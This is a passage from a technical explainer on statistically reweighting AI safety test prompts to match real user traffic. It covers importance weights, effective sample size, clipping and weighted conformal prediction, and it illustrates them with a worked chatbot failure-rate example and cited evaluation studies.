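Sarig and colleagues also advise against using raked weights to study a subgroup, since the weights may be wrong for combinations of traits. Raking may also converge very slowly if two tables overlap and disagree, for example if a table of language by age implies more English than a table of language by topic. According to *Utility and Disclosure Risk for Differentially Private Synthetic Categorical Data* (2022), it occasionally fails to converge in such cases even after a large number of steps. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) warns that some weights can become extreme and suggests trimming them, which makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias.

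### Weights from a classifier

With many traits, or traits such as length that vary continuously, a developer can avoid cells altogether. The developer pools the test inputs with a set of real ones and trains a classifier to estimate p̂(x), the probability that an input like x came from real use. Each test case then gets the weight

w(x) = [p̂(x) / (1 − p̂(x))] × (number of test inputs / number of real inputs)

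To see why, consider the inputs of kind x in the pool. The number from real use is proportional to p(x) times the total number of real inputs, and the number from the test is proportional to q(x) times the total number of test inputs. The odds that an input of kind x is real are therefore w(x) times the ratio of real to test inputs in the pool, and the last factor in the formula cancels that ratio.

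In the running example, suppose the developer pools the 10,000 test prompts with 10,000 logged ones. The pool contains 1,000 emotional conversations from the logs and 100 from the test, so a good classifier gives each emotional conversation a p̂ of 0.909 and a weight of 0.909/0.091, or 10. Some software trains the classifier to recognise test inputs instead, in which case the odds in the formula must be inverted.

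This method needs real inputs but no graded responses to them. It fails when the classifier separates real inputs from test inputs too well, because an input given a probability of 1 of being real gets an infinite weight. Tibshirani and colleagues had this problem with one type of classifier, which gave a probability of exactly 1 in about 2 percent of cases, so they limited p̂ to between 0.01 and 0.99. With equal numbers of real and test inputs, that caps the weights at 99. The cap keeps the weights finite, but it doesn't add test cases that resemble the missing kind of input.

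A classifier can also pick up differences that have nothing to do with failure. If staff write their test prompts without typing errors and users don't, the few test prompts with errors will get very large weights. Sarig and colleagues use a version of logistic regression that reduces or removes the influence of traits that don't help distinguish the sample from the population. It keeps traits that distinguish them well but are irrelevant to the outcome, and the researchers recommend removing those by hand.

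Choosing the traits is especially hard for text. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), which trained 81 models on real users' prompts, notes that a shift between huge collections of prompts is hard even to define. A developer can use a neural network to turn each message into a list of numbers and give those to the classifier, but the numbers may not capture whatever makes the model fail.

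### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Pollsters often want to estimate opinion in a small region where a national poll has only a few respondents. Their usual method, *multilevel regression with post-stratification*, fits a multilevel model that predicts people's answers from their traits, then averages the predictions, weighting each combination of traits by its share of the population. The model pulls estimates for small groups towards the overall pattern and leaves estimates for large groups almost unchanged.

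Suppose, as a simple version, that the developer treats the overall failure rate for less-tested languages, 0.5 percent, as equivalent to 200 extra prompts with one failure.

| Prompts in one language | Failures | Raw failure rate | Estimate after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 0.45% |
| 20 | 1 | 5% | 0.91% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 4.6% |

With 20 prompts, a single failure is weak evidence that the system does unusually badly in that language, so the estimate stays near 0.5 percent. With 2,000 prompts, the estimate depends more on the language's own results than on the general pattern. In a real multilevel model, the data also determine how strongly to pool.

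Pooling gives steadier results than post-stratification when cells are small. It also produces an estimate for a cell with no test cases, but that estimate comes from other cells. If the model fails unusually often in one rare language, pooling can make the failure rate for that language look ordinary, which is a serious drawback in a safety test.

Like post-stratification, the method also needs the population share of every combination of traits. Marbach notes that political scientists who estimate missing shares from survey data usually ignore the uncertainty this adds and report intervals that are too narrow. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, identify the method's main assumption as *transportability*, another name for the covariate-shift condition.

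### HUMAINE and weighting to a census

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) applied a model of this type to people's preferences between chatbots. The project, HUMAINE, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, a company that runs a paid research panel and employs all three researchers. Participants came from 22 overlapping strata defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant held a conversation of at least three turns on a topic of their choice. Every message went to two unnamed chatbots at once, and the participant then said which was better overall and on four narrower measures.

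The analysis gives each of the 28 models an overall skill score and adjusts it up or down for each age group, ethnic group and political group. Petrova and colleagues then average the adjustments, weighting each group by its census share. Because the adjustments add together, the calculation needs only the share of each group, not of every combination of groups. Adding them also means the analysis can't detect a preference specific to, say, young conservatives.

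Rankings depended most on age. The table gives the average number of places between a model's rank within a group and its overall rank.

| Trait | Average rank shift |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Politics | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

For example, Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it ranked second and tenth among the same age groups. A ranking based mostly on young volunteers would therefore have placed it too high. However, changes in rank can exaggerate differences in preference, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so a tiny change in score could move a model several places.

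The weights correct for the mix of ages, ethnic groups and political groups, but not for unweighted traits such as education, or for the differences between paid panelists and other members of the same groups that affect any paid panel. The results are also weak evidence about safety. Participants called 65 percent of comparisons a tie on the measure that combined trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10 percent on the overall choice. Petrova and colleagues suggest that people seldom get a chance to judge safety in open conversations.

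Census weights make a sample represent the general public rather than the people who use an AI system. Suppose people aged 55 and over make up 40 percent of adults but send 10 percent of a chatbot's messages. A new model wins 40 percent of its comparisons with the old one among these people and 55 percent among younger adults. With census weights, the new model wins 49 percent of comparisons overall and so loses to the old model. With weights based on messages, it wins 53.5 percent and should replace the old model.

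Census weights could be right for a system that a government plans to offer every resident. For a claim about current users, the developer needs to know the make-up of those users, counted in the same unit as the claim. Census shares may also be unavailable for a useful trait such as party identification, which Marbach notes that censuses rarely record.

### Doubly robust estimation

Weights model who is in the sample, while multilevel regression models the outcome. A *doubly robust* estimator uses both. Let μ̂(x) be the loss that a model predicts for input x. The estimate is

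R̂ = average of μ̂(x) over target inputs + average of w(x) × (y − μ̂(x)) over the sample

where y is the graded loss. The first term is the predicted failure rate in real use. The second uses the test results to correct the predictions.

In large samples, the estimator gives the right answer if either the predictions or the weights are right. If the predictions are right on average for every kind of input, the errors y − μ̂(x) average zero, so the second term also averages zero, even with wrong weights. If the weights are right, the second term equals the average prediction error in the target population, which cancels the error in the first term.

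In the running example, suppose the loss model predicts a 1 percent failure rate for emotional conversations instead of 2 percent. Suppose also that the weights are the same wrong ones as before, which treat emotional conversations as 5 percent of use.

| Method | Weights | Loss model | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Wrong | Not used | 0.315% |
| Loss model only | Not used | Wrong | 0.31% |
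| Doubly robust | Right | Wrong | 0.41% |
| Doubly robust | Wrong | Right | 0.41% |
| Doubly robust | Wrong | Wrong | 0.36% |

When the weights and the loss model are both wrong, the combined estimate still has an error, but it is half as large as the error from using either alone. This error comes from multiplying the error in the weights by the error in the loss model's predictions, so it is small when both are small. If the weights are very wrong, the combined estimate's error can exceed that of the loss model alone.

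Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the approach on ratings of chatbot responses. They made the raters and conversations in the sample differ from those in the target population, and removed some ratings to imitate raters dropping out. To help predict the missing ratings, they used scores from language models instructed to rate as a person with particular traits would. One dataset, based on conversations from the PRISM collection, used ratings by GPT-5 in place of human ones. Another, DICES, had human ratings of harmfulness. The table shows the average error and how often a nominal 95 percent interval contained the true value.

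| Method | Error, PRISM (scale of 1 to 100) | Intervals correct, PRISM | Error, DICES (scale of 1 to 4) | Intervals correct, DICES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted average | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weights only | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Doubly robust, weights from separate models | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights estimated directly | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

On both datasets, weighting alone was worse than making no adjustment. This may be partly because this version divides by the number of cases instead of the sum of the weights. If the weights average 0.7 instead of 1, for instance, an average rating of 80 becomes 56. The result also reflects how hard it is to estimate weights for text.

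The most accurate method estimates the weights directly instead of dividing one uncertain probability by another. It chooses the function w that minimises the average of w² over the sample minus twice the average of w over the target inputs. If nobody drops out, the best w for each kind of input is the true importance weight, p(x)/q(x). Even so, the method's intervals on DICES contained the true value only 86 percent of the time.

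Guerdan and colleagues measured average ratings, which every case helps to estimate. Rare failures are harder to estimate because a loss model trained on the developer's 10,000 prompts would have only about 16 failures to learn from. The method also assumes that people with the same traits rate the same content alike in the sample and the target population, so it does not correct for differences in how those people rate.

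### Checking the weights

Some errors in the weights are easy to detect. The weights should average 1 over the sample, as Enabe and Provasi point out, and the weighted sample should reproduce anything the developer knows about the target population, such as the average message length. Sarig and colleagues measure the remaining imbalance in a trait with the standardised difference:

|weighted sample mean − target mean| / standard deviation in the target

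Emotional conversations make up 1 percent of the developer's unweighted sample and 10 percent of use, a gap of 0.09. A yes-or-no trait with a 10 percent share has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the standardized difference is 0.09/0.3, or 0.3. After weighting, it is zero. This confirms little beyond the arithmetic, because post-stratification forces the sample to match use on the traits used for weighting.

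Traits that the developer did not use in the weighting are more informative. Suppose the weighted emotional conversations average 12 messages and the real ones average 60, with a standard deviation of 40. The standardised difference is 1.2, so the test conversations are far too short, even though emotional conversations make up the right share of the weighted sample. The developer could weight by length too, if the test includes some long conversations. The developer should also check combinations of traits. In the raking example, the totals for language and conversation type match, but the share of emotional conversations in other languages could still be badly wrong.

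Leaving a trait out of the weights biases the result only if, among cases with the same weight, the trait is related both to who is in the sample and to how often the model fails. The developer can add a suspected trait to the weights and see how far the estimate moves. Adding every available trait is unwise, because irrelevant ones make the weights more uneven without reducing the bias.

Matei and Ranalli note in Statistics Canada's journal that researchers observe the outcome only for people who responded. The developer therefore cannot weight by the failure itself, even if it influences who is in the data. The nearest substitute is to weight by traits associated with bad replies.

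Groups with no test cases need separate treatment. If the sample contained no emotional conversations, software that rescales the other weights to average 1 would estimate a failure rate of 0.233 percent. That estimate is correct only if the missing conversations fail as often as the rest. The developer should list every kind of real input with no test cases, publish its share of use, and apply the bounds for missing groups. If emotional conversations make up 10 percent of use and fail at most ten times as often as the others, the overall rate is at most 0.44 percent.

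### A failure that weights cannot see

Weights cannot correct a changed failure rate within a group, and these checks do not detect one. Suppose the model fails in 2 percent of the emotional conversations that staff scripted for the test, but in 6 percent of real ones. The true failure rate is

0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.81 percent

The weighted estimate is still 0.41 percent. The weights average 1, the groups have the right shares, and no group is empty. A doubly robust estimator would also give 0.41 percent, because its loss model is fitted to the same scripted conversations.

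*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated customers with people in tests of a customer-service agent. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight. In the study, 451 people played the customer instead, on the same 165 tasks and with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose language models, and its success rate reached 77.8 percent with some of them.

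The customers simulated by GPT-4o had the same tasks as the human customers, so weights based on task type would all equal 1 and change nothing. The two groups differed in behavior. GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its turns, compared with 15.3 percent for people, and it tended to volunteer details that people left out until asked. Weighting by style would be impractical. Only 1 percent of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29 percent of people's, so each short turn would have to count 29 times.

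The human figure comes from participants who were paid to act out a written task, most of them English speakers in the United States, so it is not the rate for real customers. Simulated users can also make a system look worse. The agent did worse with four models specially trained to imitate people than with actual people. The researchers attribute this to those models' difficulty in following complex instructions. A developer therefore cannot assume a standard correction for simulated users.

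The kinds of failure can change as well as the overall rate. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that agents took the right action with the wrong details in 32.2 percent of cases with simulated users. With human users, the rate ranged from 23.2 to 45.8 percent across groups and was highest for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated rate understates this group's rate by 13.6 percentage points, though it might look realistic because it falls inside the human range.

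## Checking how much information survives the weighting

Weighting corrects the developer's estimate on average, but it makes any single result less precise. The developer runs the test only once and needs to know how far that result is likely to be from the truth.

### The variance of a weighted estimate

The weighted estimate is the average of wy over n test cases, where w is a case's importance weight and y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the cases are independent, the variance of this average is the variance of a single term divided by n:

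variance = (E[w²y] − R²) / n

E is the average over the sample's mix of prompts, and R is the true failure rate. Each group contributes the product of its share of the sample, its squared weight, and its failure rate.

| Group | Share of sample | Squared weight | Failure rate | Contribution to E[w²y] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine chats | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| Less-tested languages | 0.09 | 11.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
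| Long emotional conversations | 0.01 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| All | | | | 0.0254 |

The weighted estimate from 10,000 prompts has a standard error (the square root of the variance) of 0.16 percentage points. A random sample of 10,000 real conversations would have a standard error of 0.064 points. Since variance is inversely proportional to sample size, the weighted estimate is only as precise as one from about 1,600 random conversations.

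Emotional conversations make up 1 percent of the prompts but account for 79 percent of the variance. The developer expects two failures among them, and about half of the estimate would come from those two. There is a 13 percent chance of seeing no failures among these conversations.

### Kish's effective sample size

This calculation uses the failure rate in each group, which the developer knows only roughly. Most people therefore use a simpler formula that needs only the weights. Suppose that the weights are fixed numbers and that every outcome has the same variance σ². Dividing the weighted sum of outcomes by the sum of the weights gives an estimate with variance

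σ² × Σw² / (Σw)²

A simple random sample of size m has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

*Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) credits the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. The result equals n when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single case holds nearly all the weight. In the running example, the weights average 1 and their squares average 2.4, so the 10,000 prompts count as about 4,170 equally weighted ones.

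The mean squared weight also measures how different the two mixes are. Subtracting 1 from it gives the *chi-squared divergence* of the target population from the sample:

χ² = Σ (p − q)² / q

Here p is each group's share of use and q is its share of the sample. The three groups contribute 0.1, 0.49 and 0.81, which sum to 1.4. The effective sample size is therefore roughly n/(1 + χ²).

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) reviews a guarantee based on the same quantity. For any loss between −1 and 1, the mean squared error of the normalised estimate is at most 4(1 + χ²)/n. In the example, this limits the typical error to 3.1 percentage points. Because the guarantee holds for every grading rule, including the worst case, it is far too loose for a failure rate of 0.41 percent.

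### Why 4,170 is too many

Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 4,170, but the estimate is actually as precise as one from about 1,600 random conversations. The formula assumes that outcomes are unrelated to the weights, and here the system fails most often where the weights are largest.

Lecture slides by Owen (2018), *Monte Carlo*, show that the average of w²y over the sample's mix equals the average of wy over the target population. For a rare failure, the variance is therefore close to R/n times the average weight of the failing conversations in real use. Kish's formula in effect uses the average weight of all conversations in real use, which is 2.4. The failing conversations have an average weight of 6.2, because almost half of them are emotional conversations with a weight of 10. Dividing 10,000 by 6.2 gives an effective sample size of about 1,600.

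Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the approximations behind the formula and conclude that it is hard to defend even as a rough estimate. One of their objections is that the same weighted sample can be good for estimating one quantity and disastrous for another, while the formula gives both the same number. They suggest multiplying each weight by the size of the outcome first. For a yes-or-no outcome, this means applying Kish's formula to the failures alone:

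(6 + 15 + 20)² / (4 + 50 + 200) ≈ 6.6

The 15.5 failures that the developer expects to see thus carry as much information as 6.6 equally weighted ones. The relative standard error is about 1/√6.6, or 39 percent. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain 41 failures and give a relative standard error of 16 percent. The effective number of failures is easy to compute from the test results, and for a rare failure it is more informative than the effective number of prompts.

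A sample with equal weights can still be too small to measure rare failures. In an example from Elvira and colleagues, the sample is drawn directly from the target population, so every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is the full n. Yet the relative error grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. By a rule of thumb in Owen's slides, estimating a failure rate R with a relative standard error of 10 percent takes about 100/R random cases. For a failure rate of 0.41 percent, that is about 24,000 conversations. With the developer's skewed mix, it would take about 150,000 prompts.

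Kish's formula can also underestimate how much information survives. Suppose the sample were 35 percent routine chats, 40 percent less-tested languages and 25 percent emotional conversations. The formula would give 10,000 such prompts an effective sample size of 7,700. They would actually provide as much information as almost 14,000 random conversations, because the sample has more cases where failures occur and the weights then scale those cases down.

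Owen works through a more extreme case, estimating the chance that a ten-task software project takes more than 70 days. A simulation that made the four critical tasks run longer had an effective sample size of only 7,470 from 200,000 draws. The variance of its estimate was still about 1,200 times lower than with ordinary random draws. A low effective sample size is therefore a reason to look more closely at the failures, but it doesn't prove that the estimate is bad.

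### How the loss grows with the number of traits

With three groups, the weights remove most of the information in the developer's sample, but the rest is still usable. Weighting on many traits can leave almost no information.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, ask how many cases a weighted estimate needs before it is likely to be close to the truth. Their answer uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the average logarithm of the weight over real use:

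D = Σ p ln(p/q)

If the log weights of real inputs cluster around this average, the required sample is roughly e^D cases. With far fewer, the method is likely to fail for at least some quantities, including the check that the weights average 1. This is because a typical real input has a weight of about e^D, so inputs like it are about e^D times rarer in the test than in use. The tester needs about that many prompts to come across one.

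The chi-squared condition instead requires a sample much larger than 1 + χ², the ordinary average of the weights over real use. Because e^D is the geometric average of the same weights, it is never larger than 1 + χ². In the running example, 1 + χ² is 2.4 and e^D is 1.4.

Two prompts would not be enough to measure a rare failure, whichever number is used. For rare events, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace the population of real inputs with only the real inputs that produce the event. For the developer's failures, this gives a threshold of about 1,100 prompts, compared with about 240 for a random sample from real use. The developer would expect only one or two failures at either threshold, so the estimate is just starting to have the right order of magnitude there.

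Suppose the developer describes each prompt by d independent numerical features. Each feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its average is half a standard deviation higher in real use than in the test. The difference on any one feature is small, since the two curves overlap by 80 percent, but a prompt's overall weight is the product of its weights on the separate features. Each feature adds 0.125 to D and multiplies the mean squared weight by e^0.25, or about 1.28.

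| Features | e^D | Mean squared weight | 10,000 prompts divided by mean squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 7,800 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 2,900 |
| 20 | 12 | 148 | 67 |
| 50 | 520 | 268,000 | less than 1 |
| 100 | 268,000 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | less than 1 |

At 100 features, 10,000 prompts are too few by either measure. In nearly three out of four tests of this size, no prompt would have a weight above about 1,800, and the weights in those tests would average about 0.16 instead of 1. If failures were unrelated to the features, the weighted estimate would be about a sixth of the true failure rate, because it would miss the kinds of prompt that were too rare in testing to turn up.

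The two measures differ by a factor of 12 at 20 features and by more than 200,000 at 100. The mean squared weight determines the variance, which a few very large but very unlikely errors can dominate. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, points out that the mean squared error can even be infinite while the method almost always gives small errors. For a failure rate, which cannot exceed 100 percent, e^D is the better guide to whether a single test will probably come close to the true rate. The chi-squared condition is safer for a developer who wants to quote a standard error. The choice does not always matter. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, found that the two approaches gave the same growth rates for their rare-event simulations.

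Neither measure gives a sample size that the developer can adopt as is. The threshold e^D is only approximate because the log weights vary, with a spread of 3.5 at 50 features. The threshold of 520 prompts could therefore be off by a factor of about 34 in either direction, so 10,000 prompts may not be enough. Owen calculates that guaranteeing 95 percent confidence from the theorem as published would require a sample at least 6.55 trillion times e^D. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the tightest error bounds.

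### Weights built on text embeddings

A text embedding, the list of numbers by which a neural network represents a message, usually has hundreds or thousands of coordinates. These coordinates are not independent, so the table overstates the damage for a given number of them. The damage depends on how far apart the two distributions are, as Sanz-Alonso stresses, and adding dimensions does harm only because it tends to move the distributions apart. Sixteen features that each shift by half a standard deviation have the same effect as one feature that shifts by two.

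The developer can use this to work out how many differences the weights can correct for. To keep an effective sample size of 1,000 out of 10,000 prompts, the mean squared weight must stay below 10, which allows about nine independent shifts of half a standard deviation. A classifier trained on the raw embedding can produce weights that correct for irrelevant differences, such as typing errors, which leaves room for fewer relevant ones.

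It is therefore better to reduce the embedding to a few traits that plausibly affect the failure rate, such as topic, language and signs of distress, and to weight by those. However, the weighting won't correct for any relevant trait the developer leaves out. *OTROPE* (2026) avoids probability ratios by using optimal transport, which finds the way to move one set of points onto another with the least total movement, but it applies this to models' responses rather than users' prompts.

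### What the remedies cost

Several adjustments make weights less extreme. The table shows the average result of each in the running example. Total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error.

| Weights | Average estimate | Standard error | Total error | Kish's effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 0.41% | 0.16 points | 0.16 points | 4,170 |
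| Two smaller groups merged | 0.32% | 0.10 points | 0.14 points | 5,000 |
| Clipped at 5 | 0.31% | 0.10 points | 0.14 points | 5,470 |
| Clipped at the 95th percentile | 0.28% | 0.09 points | 0.16 points | 5,760 |
| Square roots of the weights, rescaled | 0.24% | 0.07 points | 0.19 points | 8,660 |
| No weights | 0.155% | 0.04 points | 0.26 points | 10,000 |

The true rate is 0.41 percent in every row. Kish's effective sample size increases from row to row as the average estimate moves further from that rate. A developer who picked the weights with the highest effective sample size would therefore not weight the sample.

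The mildest adjustment is *normalising*, or dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases. It helps most when the outcome is large and fairly constant, as with the chatbot ratings that Guerdan and colleagues averaged. It changes almost nothing for rare failures, because most outcomes are zero. Normalising introduces a bias proportional to 1/n, and it requires overlap even for kinds of prompt on which the system never fails.

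*Coarser groups* replace several weights with one. Merging less-tested languages and emotional conversations gives both a weight of 4. The merged group's failure rate in the test is 0.65 percent, because nine in ten of its test prompts come from the safer of the two groups. In real use only three in four prompts come from that group, so the estimated failure rate is too low.

*Smoothing* pulls all the weights towards 1. One method, sometimes called tempering, raises each weight to a power below 1, as in the row with square roots. Another fits a smooth curve to the largest weights and replaces them with values from the curve, which reduces a single extreme weight while still taking the other large weights into account. Enabe and Provasi penalise a high mean squared weight while they train the network that estimates the weights. In each case, kinds of input that are common in use and rare in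 the test lose some of their influence.

*Clipping* sets a maximum weight. With a limit of 5, emotional conversations count as 5 percent of use instead of 10, which lowers the estimate by 0.1 points. The limit can also be a percentile of the weights. Hennhöfer and Preisach clip at the 5th and 95th percentiles, which is reasonable when extreme weights are mostly noise. In the running example, the 95th percentile is 3.33, so this rule would cut the weight of emotional conversations by two-thirds just because they are rare in the test.

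Clipping the weights at 5 reduces total error slightly, from 0.16 to 0.14 points, but it is still misleading for a safety claim. Random error makes the estimate too high about as often as too low, and the standard error reflects it. The bias from clipping always lowers the estimate here, because the clipped conversations fail more often than average, and the standard error does not include it. The developer would therefore report a lower failure rate with a narrower range.

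If the developer added 1.645 standard errors to the clipped estimate and presented the result as a 95 percent upper bound, that bound would be below the true rate about 25 percent of the time under the usual normal approximation, instead of the intended 5 percent. With 100,000 prompts, it would be too low about 93 percent of the time, because the standard error shrinks while the bias stays the same. A formal certificate therefore has to allow for the weight that clipping removed.

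The developer can't find the best limit from the test results either. The bias from clipping depends on the failure rate in the conversations whose weights the limit reduces, and the test contains only about two failures from them. Reporting the estimate with and without clipping is more honest. A large gap between the two estimates shows that the result depends on a few heavily weighted cases.

### Warning signs

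The easiest check is the largest single weight as a share of the total. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the expected share be below a threshold such as 1 percent. In a first attempt at the software-project simulation, Owen stretched all ten tasks fourfold, and one of the 10,000 draws held 43 percent of the weight, with an effective sample size of 4.9 for the whole set.

The developer's sample passes this check because each emotional conversation holds only 0.1 percent of the total weight. But a single *failing* emotional conversation accounts for about 24 percent of the estimate. When failures are rare, the developer should look at each failure's share of the weighted failures and read the transcripts with the largest shares to make sure the grader was right.

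Other formulas for the effective sample size also use only the weights, and they give very different results. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021) gives one based on the largest weight, which yields an effective sample size of 1,000 for the developer's prompts. Sanz-Alonso suggests one based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which yields about 7,060. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) examines the broader family of such formulas. None of these numbers depends on which prompts led to failures, so none can replace the count of effective failures.

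A small estimated standard error provides little reassurance, because the developer calculates it from the same few failures. In the 13 percent of tests with no failures among the emotional conversations, the estimate would be around 0.21 percent and its estimated standard error about 0.07 percentage points, less than half the true one. The estimate would therefore look most precise when it was furthest below the true value. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove more generally that, for any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will very probably be below that tolerance, however far apart the two distributions are.

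Copying prompts can also hide the loss of information. A developer might build a test set by drawing 10,000 prompts with replacement from the original set, in proportion to their weights. The new prompts would all have equal weight, so Kish's formula would give an effective sample size of 10,000. But the thousand or so emotional conversations would be copies of the original hundred, and the standard error would rise slightly, to 0.17 points. A classifier too weak to distinguish test prompts from users' prompts can also hide a problem, because it gives every prompt a weight near 1, and the test set then appears to match real use perfectly.

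The most serious problem, a test that misses a large part of real use, may not show in the spread of the weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example that is easy to adapt to a chatbot. Suppose one kind of conversation makes up half of real use but only one in a million of the prompts the developer can draw. A test of 10,000 prompts will miss it 99 percent of the time. When it does, every prompt in the test has the same weight, 0.5. The effective sample size is 10,000 and each prompt has only 0.01 percent of the total weight, yet half of real use is absent. The only sign of this is that the weights average 0.5 instead of 1, and normalising the weights removes that sign.

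*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) reports a related problem with weighting logged responses to compare language models. Stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1 percent of the sample to over 80 percent, but the weighted scores still ranked pairs of models correctly only 47 percent of the time. The logs contained too few responses of the kind the other models typically write.

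They derive a lower limit on the standard error that depends on coverage. If a region makes up a share α of the target and β of a sample of size n, and outcomes within it have a standard deviation of at least σ, the standard error is at least σα/√(βn). For the developer's emotional conversations, that is 0.14 × 0.1/√(0.01 × 10,000) = 0.0014, or 0.14 points. This group accounts for most of the 0.16-point standard error, so making the other weights more even would hardly reduce it.

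To find a region missing from the test, the developer has to start from real conversations instead of test prompts. The developer can take a random sample of logged conversations and count the test prompts similar to each one. In the hypothetical case, half of the logged conversations would have no similar prompt in the test, even though every weight looked normal.

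## Restating the guarantee after weighting

Weighting moves the developer's estimate to 0.41 percent, but a risk guarantee needs an upper bound. One option is to add 1.645 estimated standard errors to the weighted estimate. In the running example, that bound falls below the true rate in about 14 percent of tests instead of the intended 5 percent, mostly in tests with no failures among the emotional conversations. Other bounds hold at any sample size, but they are wider.

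### Weighted conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction gives every calibration case the same influence on the threshold. Tibshirani and colleagues give each case influence in proportion to its importance weight:

1. Score the n calibration cases as usual and find each one's weight, w(xᵢ).
2. Find the weight of the new input, w(x).
3. Divide all n + 1 weights by their sum, so that they become shares that add up to 1.
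4. Give the new case a score of infinity, because its true score is unknown.
5. Starting from the lowest score, add up the shares until they reach 1 − α. The score at that point is the threshold.
6. Return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the cases were exchangeable and the developer saw all n + 1 without knowing which was new, each would be equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, a case with a weight of 10 is ten times as likely to be the new one as a case with a weight of 1, so each case's probability of being new is its share of the total weight. The new score is therefore at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. Setting the unknown score to infinity can only raise the threshold, so the guarantee still holds. Since only the shares matter, the developer needs to know the weights only up to a constant factor.

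The threshold now depends on the new input. With a 5 percent error target and weights that average 1, a finite threshold requires about 13 calibration cases for a routine chat and about 190 for an emotional conversation.

The same weights can correct the safety filter that missed 13 percent of failures in use. Weighting raises emotional conversations from 13 to 49 percent of the total weight of the 999 bad responses. The threshold is then raised until the filter misses about 5 percent of failures by weight. The stricter filter will also block more harmless responses.

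Angelopoulos and colleagues weight conformal risk control in a similar way. The developer picks the least cautious setting λ for which

[w(x₁)L₁(λ) + … + w(xₙ)Lₙ(λ) + w(x)B] / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)] ≤ α

Suppose nine of the developer's 16 failures are in routine chats, five in less-tested languages and two in emotional conversations. This system passed the unweighted rule at a target of 0.2 percent. For a new routine chat, the weighted average is 0.43 percent, so the system fails the weighted rule. Aldirawi and colleagues also extend their version, which covers losses that can rise as caution increases, to importance weights.

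### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tried weighted conformal prediction, with a target of 90 percent coverage, on 1,503 measurements of the noise from airfoils (wing sections). In each of 5,000 trials, they split the data at random, fitted a regression on one quarter, calibrated on another and tested on the remaining half. They also built a shifted test set by resampling that half to make certain values of two of the five features more common.

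| Method | Test data | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | No shift | 90.2% |
| Unweighted | Shifted | 82.2% |
| True weights | Shifted | 90.8% |
| Weights estimated by logistic regression | Shifted | 91.0% |
| Weights estimated by random forests | Shifted | 91.0% |

Weighting restored average coverage, but coverage varied more from trial to trial. The researchers then ran the unweighted method on unshifted data, cutting the number of calibration cases to the effective sample size. The spread in coverage was almost the same as with weights, so the loss of information explains the extra variation.

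The results with estimated weights are encouraging, but the experiment was an easy case. The data had only five features, whereas text has no such short list, and the researchers had built in exactly the form of shift that logistic regression assumes. Random forests do not assume that form and still reached the target, although some of their prediction intervals were much longer.

### The average sample and the sample in hand

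The 90.8 percent is an average over 5,000 calibration samples, and the conformal guarantee also holds only on average. In *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) notes that without a shift, when scores are continuous and the calibration sample is large, about half of all calibration samples give coverage below the target. In one of the paper's simulations with a shift, weighted conformal sets fell short of their 95 percent target for 52 to 60 percent of calibration samples.

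A developer who publishes the claim "fewer than 0.5 percent of responses fail" has one test and one system, so a guarantee that holds only on average over hypothetical tests is of little use. The claim needs a guarantee for the sample in hand: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the error rate in use is at most α. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard name for this kind of guarantee, *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. The exact binomial bound already gives such a guarantee when the sample matches real use.

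*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves a weighted guarantee of this kind for bounded losses that change in only one direction as the system becomes more cautious. The guarantee applies at a sample size fixed in advance, so a developer cannot rely on it if they keep adding prompts until the bound looks good.

### Four bounds for the running example

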